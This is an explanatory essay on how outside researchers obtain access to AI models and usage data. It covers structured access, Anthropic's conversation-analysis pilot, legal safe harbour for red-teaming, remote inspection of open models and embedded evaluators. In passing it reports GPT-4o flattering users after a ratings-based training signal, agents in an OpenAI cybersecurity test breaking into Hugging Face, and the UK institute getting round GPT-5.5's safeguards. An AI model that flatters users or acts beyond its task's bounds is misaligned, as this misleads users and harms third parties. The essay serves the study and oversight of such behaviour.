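Companies collect feedback from paid raters and users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Outsiders could observe the flattery, but to test OpenAI's explanation they would have needed the ratings and a way to retrain the model without that signal.

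*WildFeedback* (2024) offers a partial substitute. It uses a language model to find signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what WildChat users wrote next, such as thanks or a complaint. The model found 74 per cent of the signs of satisfaction that human labellers had marked, but only 48 per cent of the signs of dissatisfaction. The labellers themselves often disagreed about dissatisfaction. The method can't detect people who were unhappy with an answer and left without saying so.

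Developers reveal little about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained its o3 and o4-mini models on public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. This description would fit almost any commercial model. Alibaba's similar secrecy about Qwen's training data kept outsiders from settling why training it with random rewards improved its mathematics scores.

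Researchers can use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to find out when a behaviour began. If a finished model deceives its users, for example, they can test whether it already did so before reinforcement learning. If they have only the finished model, they can't separate the effects of the training stages.

### Closed models and structured access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts access to closed models into levels. With black-box access, an outsider can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internals, and white-box access reveals all of them. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, logs and "helpful-only" models, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests.

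Testers need helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could give a correct explanation. If it could, someone who gets around the refusal could use that explanation.

Structured access is the main proposal for letting outsiders study closed models without giving them a copy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. A shortage of any of these can spoil a study. Besiroglu and colleagues also ask how to choose the researchers fairly, since a programme that admits only well-known universities would add to existing inequalities.

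Government institutes have had deeper access than most academics, but they also depend on the companies' cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

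### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic has tried structured access to usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They used a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues had developed for the company's own research. It works like this:

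1. The researchers write questions, such as whether Claude disagrees with the user at any point.
2. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers the questions.
3. The tool groups similar answers, and Claude writes a description of each group. The tool discards groups with too few conversations or users.
4. Anthropic's staff check the descriptions and send them to the researchers with the counts. The researchers never see a conversation.

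Anthropic could review the results only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude. The groups were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Stanford's group found that people hand over consequential work, such as legal and financial questions, more often than earlier research had suggested.

The main weakness is that the researchers can't check Claude's answers against the conversations. In a made-up example from Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Claude has to state every user's attitude to running and might conclude that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes it. Similarly, if a question makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, Claude will report far too many. The partners tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the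 transcripts, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because its wording had probably misled Claude.

The minimum group size also makes rare failures harder for safety researchers to study. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of this size, and the tool would probably discard it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not, but they did link one group to a popular piece of software. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare failures.

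Anthropic's own researchers still have access to more data. When they studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they could check Claude's labels against automatic records of whether a session had changed any code. The pilot also left out business customers, and its partners were groups that Anthropic already knew. The pilot took about six months, and Anthropic says the work was slow and resource-intensive, so the programme may be hard to expand.

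Some academics are collecting their own data. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform for analysing real conversations. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who co-leads the platform, objects that nobody can corroborate what companies publish about their users.

### Legal protection and free credits

A researcher who tries to make a commercial model misbehave often breaks its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, and that some researchers fear lawsuits. These fears may lead them to choose milder tests or to tell only close colleagues what they find. These observations come from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem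 is.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect these people's accounts from suspension. An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so companies could let universities or non-profits decide which accounts to protect, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. The US Department of Justice has set a precedent in computer security by advising against charging people for good-faith research.

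These commitments would require little of companies, but they would cover only the tests that customers can already run. They wouldn't give anyone access to logs, training data or weights.

Some companies also give researchers free credits for queries. Anthropic gave the Imperial College team $1,000 in credits and offered more. Agent tests cost $2 a trial, so $1,000 pays for 500 trials, about a third of the number needed per model in a comparison that can detect a difference of 5 percentage points. Larger grants would remove this limit, but credits usually provide only black-box access. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers who know someone at a company seem to have a better chance of getting credits.

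### Remote inspection of open models

Even when the weights are free, a large model may not fit on a university's machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, while a server with eight H100s has 640 GB. The paper also surveys 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 61 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent on a general-knowledge test where guessing would score 25 per cent. More capable models were available, though some of these researchers may have preferred small models because they are easier to understand.

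Their solution is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded on its own GPUs. A researcher uses it through a programming library called NNsight:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code on a laptop, saying which internal values to read or change.
2. NNsight turns the code into a graph, a list of operations and the places where they attach to the model, and sends it to NDIF.
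3. NDIF runs the model and carries out each operation at its place in the calculation. Several researchers can use the same copy of the model at once.
4. It sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

In one example, a researcher sets three internal values in a Llama model to 10, which makes it produce "lie" where it would have produced "truth". This takes only a few lines of code, and the researcher doesn't have to download the model or reserve a cluster.

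NDIF mainly solves compute and engineering problems, because anyone may copy the models it offers. A company could in principle offer the same kind of access to a closed model, but it would have to restrict what researchers could save, or they might be able to copy valuable parts of the model.

### Outside investigators

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both non-profits, investigated the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first allowed them two days on site and later invited them back, for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them access to more material about the agents' activity than three people could read in that time, so they delegated much of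 the analysis to other AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents doing the analysis had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' analyses were often wrong or missed key details.

An evaluator can disagree with the company that gives it access. METR (2026) had access to unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and it found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

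In September both companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". The table shows the arrangements made by November, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

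| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices, with six staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Test whether models could secretly work against the company, with six staff for four months | Restricted contact with employees |
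| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Assess the company's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Examine models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators will see material that academics have rarely had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

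Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

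Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

None of these evaluators is a university, although Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician, co-founded Transluce. Universities took part in Anthropic's usage pilot but not in the Hugging Face investigation. Embedded work is a poor fit for universities because a doctoral student who spends four months inside a company may be unable to publish the results. But universities could supply people who don't depend on the companies for business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that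 Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a company should be an embedded evaluator there.

### The companies' reasons

Privacy is the hardest of the companies' objections to answer. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their employers, and removing names is not enough to keep users anonymous, as AOL found when it released search queries. Tools like Anthropic's address this concern well when a study needs only totals, but not when it depends on reading individual conversations. For studies of the second kind, researchers could ask users to donate transcripts, as WildChat did, though the donors won't be typical users.

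Security and misuse are stronger reasons to withhold weights than to refuse supervised access. A stolen copy of a helpful-only model could do harm indefinitely, but METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware and offices, so they don't need a copy. Anthropic also removed from the pilot's results descriptions of how users had evaded its safeguards. The removals affected less than 5 per cent of the conversations in each study, so the company could guard against misuse without blocking the research.

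Trade secrets cause more disputes, because details that a rival would want may also explain a risk. Reuters reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Under Anthropic's terms with METR, the company can remove narrowly defined passages but can't veto findings. METR can publicly object to a removal, so that readers at least know something is missing.

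Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies also worry that detailed logs could be used against them in court. They propose several levels of access. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that took part would get some legal protection, because without it they would have a reason to record less.

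### Whether access gets cheaper

Falling inference prices make it cheaper each year to have a model read 250,000 conversations, or to run a large open model for other researchers. They don't reduce the cost of lawyers, privacy reviewers or manual checks, and Anthropic's staff checked every group description by hand.

Compute gets cheaper over time, but permission to use companies' data and models does not get easier to obtain in the same way. A university that waits five years may be able to train a model as good as today's best, but it still won't have the records of how people used today's models. Companies do release some secrets once they lose their value, as xAI did in August 2025 when it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. User conversations stay private for much longer, and by the time a company feels safe releasing old material, safety researchers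 usually need to study something newer.

Access can also become harder to get as models improve, because their weights become more dangerous if misused and more valuable to competitors. Access changed quickly in 2026 for reasons unrelated to cost. OpenAI and Anthropic widened access after public incidents and political pressure, while the British institute lost early access to a model it had expected to test. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes outside evaluation, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that it is voluntary. A doctoral student can't safely plan a three-year thesis around access that depends on such promises.
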